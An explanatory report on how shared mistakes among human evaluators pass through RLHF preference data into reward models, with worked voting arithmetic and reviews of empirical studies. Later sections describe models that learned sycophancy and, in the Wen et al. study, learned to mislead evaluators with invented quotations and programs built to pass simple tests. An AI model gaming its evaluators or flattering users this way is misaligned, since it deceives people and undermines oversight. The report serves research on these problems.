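# When the majority of human evaluators is wrong: shared errors in preference data and what can correct them

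## How do people's comparisons become a training signal?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of the systems' output. Developers use it mostly on large language models, which first learn to generate text by predicting the next word across a very large body of writing. This gives a model fluency and a good deal of knowledge, but the model also picks up errors and abuse from that writing. Later, evaluators compare the model's answers, and developers use their choices to train it towards the kind of answer that people prefer. Evaluators, also called annotators, labelers, teachers or workers, are usually people but may be other models.

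*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains that developers ask for comparisons because people find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known early case, InstructGPT, which OpenAI built with a team of about 40 contractors. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Feedback from a small team thus affected the judges' preferences more than a hundredfold difference in size did, and feedback with that much influence also passes the team's mistakes on to the model.

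### From two answers to a score

Liu, Shi and Sun discuss a real comparison from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. A user asked whether the model knew who the South African president is. An older model, Flan-T5-XXL, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised the user to check a recent source. The evaluator was right to prefer GPT-4's answer, because Ramaphosa had succeeded Zuma in 2018.

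To turn many such choices into a training signal, developers fit a reward model. They typically take a pretrained language model, remove its output layer and attach one that returns a single number, a score, for any question and answer. They also need a rule that connects scores with choices. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and gives the probability that an evaluator prefers answer A to answer B:

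P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. If the Ramaphosa answer scores one point more than the Zuma answer, the formula gives a probability of about 73% that an evaluator picks Ramaphosa. The probability is the same whether the scores are 3 and 2 or 13 and 12, because the formula uses only the difference. A score therefore has no meaning on its own, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a reward model as a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measuring device.

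Fitting uses the formula in reverse, to work out unknown scores from known choices. The training procedure adjusts the reward model until the evaluators' choices become as probable as possible. It doesn't include checking who governs South Africa, so if 73 of every 100 evaluators had picked Zuma, it would have put Zuma one point ahead.

In the last step, the language model writes answers to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimization for this. They added a penalty for drifting too far from the model they had started with, because a model trained to maximize an imperfect score tends to learn answers that exploit the score's errors. The penalty limits how much those errors can change the model but doesn't correct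 them.

Ouyang and colleagues trained their reward model on about 33,000 prompts. For each prompt, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers, which yields between 6 and 36 pairwise comparisons. The reward model then scored new answers to about 31,000 further prompts that had no human labels. A reward model is meant to extend human judgements to new answers in this way, so a mistake about one pair can also spread to answers that no evaluator has seen.

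Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the comparisons. But Liu, Shi and Sun show that DPO rests on the same Bradley–Terry assumption, so it offers no protection against mistaken choices. Recent systems still use preference data. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data from reinforcement learning among the training material, though Anthropic does not say there whether the preferences came from people or models.

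### What the label leaves out

Little of an evaluator's original judgement reaches the training procedure. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard record of a comparison as a prompt, two answers and one binary label. It omits the evaluator's identity, reasons and confidence. Evaluators of early Claude models marked the strength of their preferences on an eight-point scale, but Lambert notes in *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF that almost everyone reduces such rankings to "chosen" and "rejected" before training.

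Largely because of cost, Ouyang and colleagues had a single contractor label most of their comparisons. They acknowledge that collecting several labels per comparison would have helped them find where contractors disagree. With one label each, a disagreement between two evaluators can show up only indirectly, when they judge similar pairs differently and the reward model has to fit both judgments. Pooling the labels therefore works like a vote among evaluators, but the data doesn't show directly how they split.

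In other datasets, several evaluators judge each pair. MultiPref contains about 10,000 pairs with four evaluators on each, and HelpSteer2 about 12,000 pairs with three to five. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) write in *Diverging Preferences* that the standard practice with such data is to train on the majority's choice. They also released the individual labels with the help of the datasets' creators. Previously, outsiders could obtain only the aggregated labels.

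Training can produce much the same reward gap between two answers whether a narrow majority of evaluators preferred one or all of them did. Zhang and colleagues fitted Bradley–Terry reward models to both datasets and found that the gap was about as large where evaluators had split as where they had agreed. This held even when they trained on every individual label instead of the majority's choice. The basic Bradley–Terry formula contributes to the problem because it has one score per answer and no term for the evaluator. In effect, it assumes that all evaluators choose by the same mechanism. Methods that estimate each evaluator's expertise relax this assumption.

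### Slips, tastes and factual errors

Evaluators often disagree. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they chose between two answers at random. Disagreements can have three different causes, which need different responses.

Some errors are random slips, as when a tired evaluator stops reading and clicks on the left-hand answer. Liu, Wang and colleagues model such carelessness by assuming that with some probability the evaluator pays attention and reports a real preference, and otherwise the label is random. People are also inconsistent with themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and the median PRISM evaluator gave conflicting scores on more than half of the pairs. Some of these conflicts may not be due to carelessness,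 since similar prompts are not identical and a person may have a reason to treat them differently.

Evaluators can disagree because their tastes or values differ. One MultiPref prompt asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two answers are 356 and 53 words long. Two careful evaluators can choose differently because one wants the considerations laid out and the other wants a quick reply, and both can be right about what they like.

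*Factual error.* An evaluator who believes that Zuma is still in office picks the Zuma answer. This evaluator has read both answers attentively and would make the same choice tomorrow, but is mistaken about a fact, unlike the reader who wants a short reply about necklaces.

Zhang and colleagues estimated how common such causes are by reading samples of the pairs on which evaluators had split. Differences over length contributed to the split in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, and errors in the answers contributed in 14% and 24%. One pair can have several causes, and the error category includes cases where evaluators may all have noticed a mistake but weighed it differently. On these figures, most disagreement does not come from an evaluator being wrong. This is the study's main conclusion and a fair objection to treating every dissenting label as noise.

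However, the figures don't measure how often evaluators are wrong together, because Zhang and colleagues selected pairs on which people disagreed. If all four evaluators of a MultiPref pair had believed that Zuma was president, the pair would have counted as high agreement.

It matters whether errors are independent or shared. A slip of the finger is independent because it gives no reason to expect the same mistake from the next evaluator. Independent slips tend to cancel when several people judge the same pair. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) reports an effect of this kind. Agreement with the researchers' own choices rose from 72% to 77% when they used the most common of three labels instead of a single one. Those choices were themselves opinions, so the gain may come partly from averaging out differences in taste.

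A shared error is a mistake that many evaluators make on the same items for the same reason. For example, they may all have learned the president's name while Zuma held office and not followed the news since. The wording of the answers can also cause shared errors. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists a tendency to prefer fluent wrong answers among the common sources of error in preference data. In the PRISM pair, the wrong answer confidently gave just a name, while the right one included a caution.

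### "Ground truth" without an answer key

Much of what evaluators compare has no answer key, unlike a question such as who is president of South Africa, which a reference book can settle. Ziegler and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, wrote that their comparisons lacked "unambiguous ground truth". On a summarization task, they agreed with their own hired labelers only 46% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Liu, Wang and colleagues make the same point about preference data in general, and add that developers still often use human labels as a gold standard.

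"Ground truth" in this literature therefore means the answer that training or testing treats as correct. Whether it is correct is a separate question, and the reply depends on what the evaluators were there to do. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three possible roles:

- *Extension.* Evaluators stand in for the designers and try to judge as the designers would. Coyne places InstructGPT here, since its developers wrote that they were aligning the system to their own preferences as researchers. An evaluator is mistaken if the designers would have chosen otherwise.
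- *Evidence.* Evaluators help to establish something that the designers do not already know. It may be a fact, such as whether a statement is true, or it may be what a community believes or prefers.
- *Authority.* Evaluators decide, as representatives of a wider public, how the system ought to behave. Their decision can settle a matter without a claim to have found the correct answer.

If evaluators supply evidence about a fact, the majority can be wrong, because the fact does not depend on them. If they supply evidence about what a community prefers, the majority preference is part of what the designers want to know, so a finding that most people like long answers is not an error. Many projects leave the evaluators' role unclear. Coyne observes that an instruction to check that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" does not specify whose standard to apply. Priorities can also change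 within a project. Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness first when they collected training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in their final evaluations. An evaluator may therefore favour a false answer because of the instructions rather than because they believe it.

Testing a reward model against the choices of new evaluators does not show whether it has learned errors that evaluators share. Ouyang and colleagues divided their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and tested on the fifth. The models predicted the unseen group's choices with 69.6% accuracy, against 72.4% for the groups they had trained on. This is good evidence that the models had not merely memorised the habits of particular people, but a model that has learned a misconception will also do well on this test when the new evaluators hold the same misconception.

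For these reasons, a mistaken majority is best studied on questions that have a right answer. On such questions, researchers can say that most evaluators are wrong without judging their tastes or values. They can also count how often this happens by collecting the votes and then comparing them with the answer key.

Developers may not need evaluators' votes when a program can check the answers. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model whose reinforcement learning stage used no human feedback, because every prompt came with an automatic test of correctness. This works for mathematics problems with known results and code with test suites. It mostly does not work for summaries of medical evidence or explanations of tax rules, even though these can also be right or wrong. Developers still depend on somebody's judgement for such material, and a misconception that most evaluators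 share can pass into the reward model unnoticed.

### An example crowd

In a hypothetical example, 100 evaluators judge items that each consist of a question and two answers, exactly one of which is right. A widespread false belief favours the wrong answer on 20% of the items, called misconception items. The rest are called ordinary items.

| Evaluators | Right on ordinary items | Right on misconception items |
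|---|---|---|
| 70 who hold the false belief | 90% | 10% |
| 30 who do not | 90% | 90% |

The two groups are equally skilled and careful on ordinary items, and everyone answers honestly. On any given item, each evaluator has the chance of being right shown in the table, and their errors are independent, so knowing one evaluator's answer does not help predict another's. The false belief is represented by the 10%, which gives 70 people the same poor odds on the same items.

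## Why does adding more evaluators not correct a shared error?

Taking the most common of three labels reduces random errors, and taking the most common of a hundred reduces them further. Condorcet's 1785 theorem shows that a majority vote between two options becomes more accurate as voters are added, provided that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong and that voters err independently. A shared misconception breaks at least one of these conditions, so adding evaluators cannot be relied on to correct it.

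### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet considered a group that decides by majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. He assumed that the voters are competent (each is right with the same probability p, which is greater than one half) and independent (whether one voter is right gives no information about whether another is). Under these conditions, the probability that the majority is right rises with the size of the group, counting only odd sizes to avoid ties, and approaches 1.

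If each voter is independently right with probability p = 0.6, the majority of 11 voters is right about 75% of the time and the majority of 101 voters about 98%. The votes behave like tosses of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. As more voters are added, the share of correct votes settles near 60% and becomes very unlikely to fall below half.

When voters are more often wrong than right, the same arithmetic means that adding voters makes the majority less accurate. If each voter has a probability p = 0.4 of being right, the majority among 11 voters is right about 25% of the time, and among 101 voters about 2%. Adding voters makes the outcome more predictable, but it makes the majority more likely to be right only when p is above one half.

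### Good on average, wrong on some items

The evaluators in the example look competent, with an average accuracy of 78.8% over all items. Those who hold the false belief are right 74% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1), and informed evaluators are right 90% of the time. A hundred independent voters with the same average accuracy would almost never produce a wrong majority.

On a misconception item, however, the right answer gets about 34 of 100 votes, with about 7 from the 70 evaluators who hold the false belief and about 27 from the 30 informed ones. This total typically varies by chance by about three votes either way, so the right answer practically never reaches a majority. On ordinary items, it gets about 90 votes and practically always wins. The majority is therefore right on about 80% of all items, while each informed evaluator is right on 90%.

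Condorcet's independence condition fails here. The evaluators' errors are independent on any given item, but they are correlated across the whole set of items, because one evaluator's error makes it more likely that the item involves the misconception. If one randomly chosen evaluator gets an item wrong, the chance that a second evaluator also gets it wrong rises from 21% to 45%.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) attributes such links between voters to common causes. Voters may have seen the same evidence, learned the same concepts and methods, or worked in the same noisy room. Secret ballots do not remove these influences. Keeping evaluators apart does not help either, because two contractors who have never met may have read the same outdated article.

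One way to repair the theorem is to require independence only once the common causes are held fixed. In the example, this means looking at ordinary items and misconception items separately. But the repaired theorem also requires voters to be right more often than not in each case, and an evaluator drawn from the crowd is right only 34% of the time on misconception items. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, describe a fundamental tension between the two conditions. Fixing more of the circumstances makes independence more plausible, but some of those circumstances will mislead most people.

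The two authors had earlier proved a version with a weaker competence condition, which allows voters to be wrong more often than right in some situations. It requires that, for any given margin, their competence is above one half by that margin at least as often as it is below one half by the same margin. Larger groups are still more accurate under this condition, but their accuracy levels off below 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the limit as the probability that the circumstances favour the truth, plus half the probability that they favour neither side.

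For the example crowd, that limit is 80%. The crowd doesn't meet even the weaker condition, because its competence is 16 points below one half on misconception items and never 16 points above one half. Adding evaluators can therefore make its majority less accurate. The following table assumes that a developer draws evaluators for each item at random from a large population with the same 70:30 split.

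| Evaluators per item | Majority right on ordinary items | Majority right on misconception items | Majority right on all items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 34% | 78.8% |
| 3 | 97% | 27% | 83.1% |
| 5 | 99% | 22% | 83.7% |
| 11 | almost 100% | 13% | 82.6% |
| 101 | almost 100% | under 0.1% | 80.0% |

Accuracy peaks at five evaluators. Up to that point, voting removes enough slips on ordinary items to outweigh the loss on misconception items. After that, hardly any slips remain, and adding evaluators mainly eliminates the cases where right votes outnumber wrong ones by chance on a misconception item. Accuracy stays at 80% with a thousand evaluators or a million. In this example, recruiting more evaluators could correct the error only if it brought the share who hold the false belief below half.

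### How many independent voices are in a crowd?

Statisticians summarise the effect of correlation as an effective number of voices. Let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two evaluators, measured across items. The average of n correlated votes then fluctuates as much as the average of a smaller number of independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0, all n votes count in full, and if ρ is 1, they count as a single vote. With ρ = 0.2, a hundred evaluators count as 100 / 20.8, or about five. A thousand also count as about five, because the effective number of votes cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 5 here.

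Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models counted as 2.2 independent voters, and adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that figure above 2.6. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of items and the best single model on 71.8%. Kohli estimated that independent voters with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Weighting the models by accuracy added only 0.2 percentage points.

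Panels of ten people did better than panels of models, and were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent evaluators across three datasets. This is only weak evidence that people share fewer misconceptions than models do, because Kohli used the majority choice of 100 human annotators as the right answer. A mistake that most of those annotators shared would have counted as correct.

The effective number of evaluators can also make a crowd look better than it is. In the example crowd, the errors of two randomly drawn evaluators have a correlation of about 0.30, so a hundred evaluators count as roughly three. A majority of three independent evaluators with the crowd's average competence of 78.8% would be right 88% of the time, but the crowd's majority is right only 80% of the time. The formula measures only how much random variation remains in the average vote. It doesn't account for the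 fact that the average vote favors the wrong answer on misconception items.

The same distinction applies when people estimate a number and someone averages their estimates. Siqueira Neto and Fontanari (2022), in *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators*, use an identity known as the diversity prediction theorem:

(crowd's error)² = average of (individual errors)² − variance of the estimates

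Averaging removes only the part of the error on which people differ. If everyone guesses ten units too high, the variance is zero and their average is also ten units too high.

Siqueira Neto and Fontanari examined 15,455 rounds of professional economic forecasts collected by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. The crowd's forecast was off by about 20% on average, compared with about 22% for a forecaster picked at random. An earlier study of the same survey, *Wisdom of crowds* (Reia and Fontanari, 2020), replaced the economists with simulated forecasters whose errors scattered evenly around the truth. The simulated crowd beat most of its members in practically every forecast, while the real one did so in fewer than 70%. Some of the economists' shared error probably came from events that nobody could foresee rather than from a misconception, but averaging cannot remove either kind of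 error.

### The vote inside a reward model

Even when a developer collects only one label per comparison, training produces much the same result as a majority vote. Suppose that 1,000 comparisons involve the same false belief and that a different evaluator from the example crowd labels each one. About 340 labels favour the right answer and about 660 favour the wrong one. Training fits one score gap between right and wrong answers to all 1,000 labels.

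Call the gap d, the score of the right answer minus the score of the wrong one, and write σ for the logistic function. For each label, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model had assigned to the evaluator's choice. The average over the 1,000 comparisons is

L(d) = −0.34 ln σ(d) − 0.66 ln σ(−d)

The slope of this function is σ(d) − 0.34, so the loss is lowest where σ(d) = 0.34. This gives d = ln(0.34/0.66), or about −0.66, so the false answer gets the higher score. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) derives the general rule that the loss is lowest when the model's predicted probabilities equal the frequencies with which evaluators choose each answer. Ten times as many labels would make the estimate of 34% more precise, but the gap d would stay at about −0.66.

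On ordinary items, where 90% of labels are right, the same calculation gives a gap of about +2.2. In theory, the smaller gap on misconception items reflects the minority's disagreement. But a developer could not rely on seeing this difference in practice, because Zhang and colleagues found no smaller gap on contested pairs in the reward models they trained.

Developers who collect several labels per pair but train only on the majority's choice discard the dissenting labels. In the example, the right answer would then receive no support on misconception items instead of 34%. Widening the reward gap in favour of the false answer would keep lowering the loss, so the gap would grow until the limits of the training procedure stopped it. Collecting more labels and keeping only the majority's choice therefore makes the reward model more confident in the error.

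With more than two candidate answers, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) identify the hidden vote as a Borda count rather than a simple majority in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. A Borda count scores each answer by the average probability that evaluators prefer it to the alternatives. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) contains the same result, which is exact only with unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give every answer any score.

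A Borda count can occasionally rank the right answer first even when most evaluators prefer a false one. Suppose evaluators prefer the false answer to the right one 66% of the time, and a third answer is added. They prefer the right answer to the third 90% of the time, but the false answer to the third only 50% of the time. The right answer then averages 62% (from 34% and 90%) and the false one 58% (from 66% and 50%), so the right answer gets the higher score. This result depends on how the third answer compares with the other two. If evaluators preferred both answers to it equally often, the false one would stay ahead.

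A single score also cannot represent two groups of evaluators who disagree. Dumoulin and colleagues showed this with two simulated coffee drinkers, one who likes iced coffee and one who likes hot. When they pooled the drinkers' choices without recording who had made them, the trained model served lukewarm coffee, which neither wanted. In a similar test with language models, one simulated evaluator preferred short sentences and the other long ones, and training produced more medium-length sentences. Dumoulin and colleagues could separate the two coffee drinkers' preferences without knowing who had made each choice, but the same approach failed in the language test. When evaluators differ in taste, a compromise between them at least exists, but on a question of fact, the 30 informed evaluators only reduce the false answer's lead.

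Reinforcement learning can turn that lead into near-certainty. If it reaches its optimum, the odds of the right answer against the wrong one are

odds after training = odds before training × e^(d/β)

where β is the weight of the penalty for drifting from the original model. Take a language model that chooses between the two answers and initially gives the right one 90% of the time, so that its odds are 9 to 1. With d = −0.66 and β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds by about 1/760, and the model then gives the right answer about 1% of the time. The evaluators were split 34 to 66, but the trained model is almost unanimous. Halpern and colleagues warn of this effect in general terms: errors that look minor in the reward model can grow when a language model trains against it.

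A heavier penalty preserves more of the model's original behavior. With β = 1, the model would still give the right answer 82% of the time. But the penalty also applies to ordinary items, so the model learns less from the same evaluators' correct judgments.

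## Where have evaluators been found to share errors?

The example crowd is hypothetical, and real evaluators may not hold false beliefs so neatly. To show that evaluators share errors, a study needs several people to judge the same questions, all with known answers, so that researchers can check whether the errors cluster on the same items or lean in the same direction. An average error rate cannot show this, because it is the same whether evaluators each miss a random 20% of items or all miss the same 20%. The best-known studies mostly report averages, so working out what they imply about majorities takes some care.

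### Common misconceptions

To test whether language models pick up falsehoods from human writing, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions that they expected some people to answer falsely, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. Their test, *TruthfulQA*, was an early attempt to collect widespread false beliefs. The best model they tested, a version of GPT-3, gave true answers to 58% of the questions, and the largest models generally did worse than smaller ones. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 predicted seven years of bad luck, while the smallest answered only, "You smash a mirror."

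We would expect this pattern if models that imitate human writing more closely also imitate its superstitions more closely. It is indirect evidence that many people have written these falsehoods down, but Lin and colleagues did not measure how many people believe each one. Their human score of 94% comes from a single participant, who answered 250 questions with internet access and a suggested two minutes for each. One person's answers cannot show that an error is shared, and a person with a search engine poorly represents evaluators who work in a hurry.

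TruthfulQA is now mainly of historical interest. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could in theory score 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. The benchmark's creators responded with *New Improved Multiple Choice TruthfulQA* (2025), in which a model chooses between one correct and one incorrect answer of similar length and format. They judged that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest model they tested, was probably close to human performance.

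Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested evaluators' choices directly in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. Sycophancy is their term for a model seeking people's approval in unwanted ways, for instance by agreeing with a mistaken user. They compiled 266 misconceptions, some of them from TruthfulQA, and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. Evaluators then chose between an answer that corrected the user and explained the mistake, and one that agreed with the user. To make the false answers persuasive, the researchers instructed a model to deceive and kept whichever of 4,096 attempts a reward model scored highest.

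Five crowd-workers judged each pair, for a total of 1,330 judgements. They were not the users who had stated the misconception, and the researchers told them not to look anything up. Sharma and colleagues sorted the misconceptions into eight levels of difficulty, based on how likely Anthropic's Claude 2 rated each claim to be true. The easiest level included the claim that climate change is a hoax, and the hardest included the claims that the sun looks yellow from space and that waking a sleepwalker is dangerous.

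People tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably at the harder levels. Carelessness alone would not produce this pattern, because a worker who clicks at random does so equally often on easy and hard items. The errors therefore clustered on particular items, as shared errors do, though the majority may still have been right on those items. Sharma and colleagues list pooling more people's preferences as one possible way to improve reward models, and pooling would help only on items where most people choose correctly.

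The difficulty scale is also based on Claude 2's probability estimates rather than on what people believe. Claude 2 gave 76% of the claims less than a 1% chance of being true, so several levels of the scale separate claims that it rated as almost certainly false. The researchers call the dataset a proof of concept and warn that some of the supposed misconceptions may be true.

The researchers ran the same comparisons on the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. Anthropic had trained this reward model on human judgements of helpfulness and AI judgements of harmlessness. It scored the persuasive false answer above a bare denial, such as "I don't think that's right", 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the false answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the false answer scored higher 45% of the time, which is close to chance.

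A reward model this unreliable can still do damage when developers use it to select answers. For each of the hardest misconceptions, Sharma and colleagues drew 4,096 answers from a model instructed to be sycophantic and used the reward model to select the best one. The selected answer was sycophantic for about 75% of the misconceptions, compared with about 25% under an ideal scorer that always ranks truthful answers first. For roughly half of these misconceptions, a truthful answer was available but the reward model ranked a false one above it. When the researchers drew answers from a model without such instructions, however, selection by the same reward model reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured.

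They also looked for sycophancy in existing preference data. They had GPT-4 label 15,000 comparisons from an Anthropic dataset on 23 features, such as whether one answer was more truthful or more polite than the other, and then estimated how much each feature changed the probability that the evaluator preferred an answer. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features. However, no single feature shifted the probability by more than about six percentage points, and evaluators also favoured truthful answers. These comparisons have no answer key, so the result shows that evaluators tended to prefer agreement, but not whether this led them to make the same errors.

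Research on newer models has not settled how far evaluators' choices cause sycophancy. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy in 13 openly available models from five lineages at successive stages of training. Models that had only been pretrained rarely dropped a stated answer when the user objected, while every model with further training did so at least some of the time. Evaluators rewarding agreement could explain this difference, but the finding does not prove it, because the further training includes imitation of written examples as well as preference optimization. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) also note that research on sycophancy does not evaluate how people perceive it. A model's sycophancy is therefore much weaker evidence of evaluators' mistakes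 than a record of their choices.

### Confident wording

Evaluators can share an error without sharing a false belief. If they do not know whether a statement is true, they may all rely on the same cue, such as a confident tone. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested this on news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. The researchers gave language models hidden instructions to write either authoritatively and persuasively or cautiously and uncertainly. Crowd-workers marked the errors in each answer, and the researchers carefully checked 300 of the answers themselves. The table gives the share of answers in which each group found a factual error, excluding answers in which the model refused the request.

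| Style of answer | Crowd-workers found an error | Researchers found an error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction on tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowd-workers ranked the styles in the opposite order to the researchers, finding the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. A developer who relied on the crowd-workers' judgments would have chosen the least accurate style as the most accurate. Hosking and colleagues think the cautious answers contained fewer errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

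This looks like a shared error, because random mistakes would have included false alarms as well as oversights and would not have depended on the tone. In an earlier experiment, Hosking and colleagues used the most common of four workers' marks for each answer. They followed a similar procedure here, so the crowd's low rates probably reflect pooled judgments rather than individual mistakes.

Inattention does not explain the result well. As a check in the earlier experiment, the researchers mixed in answers to a different request, and workers rated these lower than the other answer in the pair over 97% of the time. Workers also marked the misplaced answers as less factual, although being off topic does not make an answer less true. Hosking and colleagues suspect that workers' overall impression of an answer influences how they judge each type of error. A confident tone could improve that impression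 for nearly everyone.

Lack of time probably contributed. The instructions told workers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but the pay was £0.60 per pair and the median worker earned more than £13 an hour. This implies workers typically spent less than three minutes checking two answers for seven kinds of error.

The standard was the researchers' own judgement, which they acknowledge was not strictly unbiased. They checked only about 60 answers in each style, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% amounts to two or three answers and may be due to chance. The gap between the researchers and the crowd is much larger. In assertive answers, the crowd reported less than a tenth as many factual errors as the researchers did.

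Answers rated as more assertive also tended to get higher quality scores from a separate group of workers, with a correlation of 0.68. In the earlier experiment, factual errors lowered quality scores much less than refusals did. Hosking and colleagues concluded that training on such scores could make models more assertive as a side effect. They saw preliminary signs of this in Llama 2, which was more assertive than other models of the same quality. However, the models differed in too many ways to isolate the cause.

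### Answers trained to win approval

Hosking and colleagues asked for confident wording. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models learn to persuade without being asked to, because training rewards approval. The researchers took two 7-billion-parameter models, one for questions about long texts and one for programming, and used reinforcement learning to train each to score well on an imitation of human judgement. Evaluators then judged answers from before and after this training without knowing which were which.

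In the reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to consult a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and decide which of two answers was correct. The model argued for one of the answers. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements. One version of the reading model was trained with a reward model for this task, and the other with a general reward model based on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two models.

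| Task and reward | Evaluators' overall error rate, before → after training | Wrong answers approved, before → after | Evaluators who became less accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 71% |
| Reading, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 76% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% | 90% |

Training raised evaluators' approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved the answers. Evaluators of the reading model trained with the task-specific reward ended up less accurate than a coin toss.

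Most evaluators became less accurate individually, so the change did not come from a few gullible people. It did not come from a lack of effort either, since readers used their full three minutes both times, and programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Wen and colleagues also trained models on whether answers were actually correct. When those models were wrong, they misled evaluators far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the change, rather than further training itself.

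The averages also allow a minimum estimate of how often a majority would have been wrong. Let s be the share of wrong answers that more than half of such evaluators would approve. Average approval is highest if everyone approves those answers and exactly half approve each of the rest, so

average approval ≤ s + (1 − s)/2

Average approval of the reading model's wrong answers was 65.1% with the task-specific reward, so a majority vote with enough evaluators would have accepted at least 30% of them, apart from sampling error. With the general reward, it would have accepted at least 40%. The averages before training were below 50%, as was the programming average after training (47.9%), so in those cases the majority could have been correct on every item. The programming result shows that evaluators made more mistakes in the same direction after training, but not that most of them were wrong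 about the same program.

The ways the models misled evaluators help to explain why people would make the same mistakes. After training, the reading model supported wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence. One evaluator accepted a false claim about academic publishing because the answer contained made-up quotations full of statistics. The model also contradicted itself less often. Before training, it sometimes began by arguing for one answer and ended by arguing for the other, which revealed the error.

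On programming problems, evaluators typically wrote a few simple tests, and the researchers had trained the model by rewarding it for passing each problem's two simplest tests. Wrong programs from the trained model could pass all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, whereas wrong programs from the original model typically failed the first. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read and had fewer separate functions to check, so evaluators had to rely even more on their tests. Evaluators who had never met made the same error because they relied on the same kind of simple tests.

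These were small models by current standards, and the evaluators worked under strict time limits. The programming result comes from only ten students and is barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). For each reading question, three to five people working without a time limit had decided the correct answer. The reading result therefore compares hurried readers with unhurried ones, which suggests that giving evaluators more time can correct some shared errors that adding more hurried evaluators cannot.

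### Unstable ratings that lean one way

When evaluators contradict themselves, averaging their ratings removes the error only if the contradictions push ratings up as often as down. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, checked this with PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. They used software to find prompts with similar meanings and counted a pair of ratings as inconsistent if the same person scored two such prompts at least 15 points apart. Of 673 pairs, 240 (36%) were inconsistent.

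Some of those differences may be reasonable. The ratings came from only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of these the researchers expected one prompt to get a higher score. In the other three, both prompts meant the same thing in different words, and people still gave them scores more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. One evaluator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a rewording of it.

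The less consistent half of evaluators was also more permissive, rating prompts as less harmful than the more consistent half did by 13.2 points on average. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the highly inconsistent evaluators, the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency, so developers could not have used them to identify these evaluators in advance.

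The result undermines the assumption that unstable ratings cancel out, but it doesn't show that the original majorities were wrong. Ghafouri and colleagues had no independent standard of harm, so the changed verdicts may be better or worse than the old ones. They leave open whether removing inconsistent evaluators would improve a reward model.

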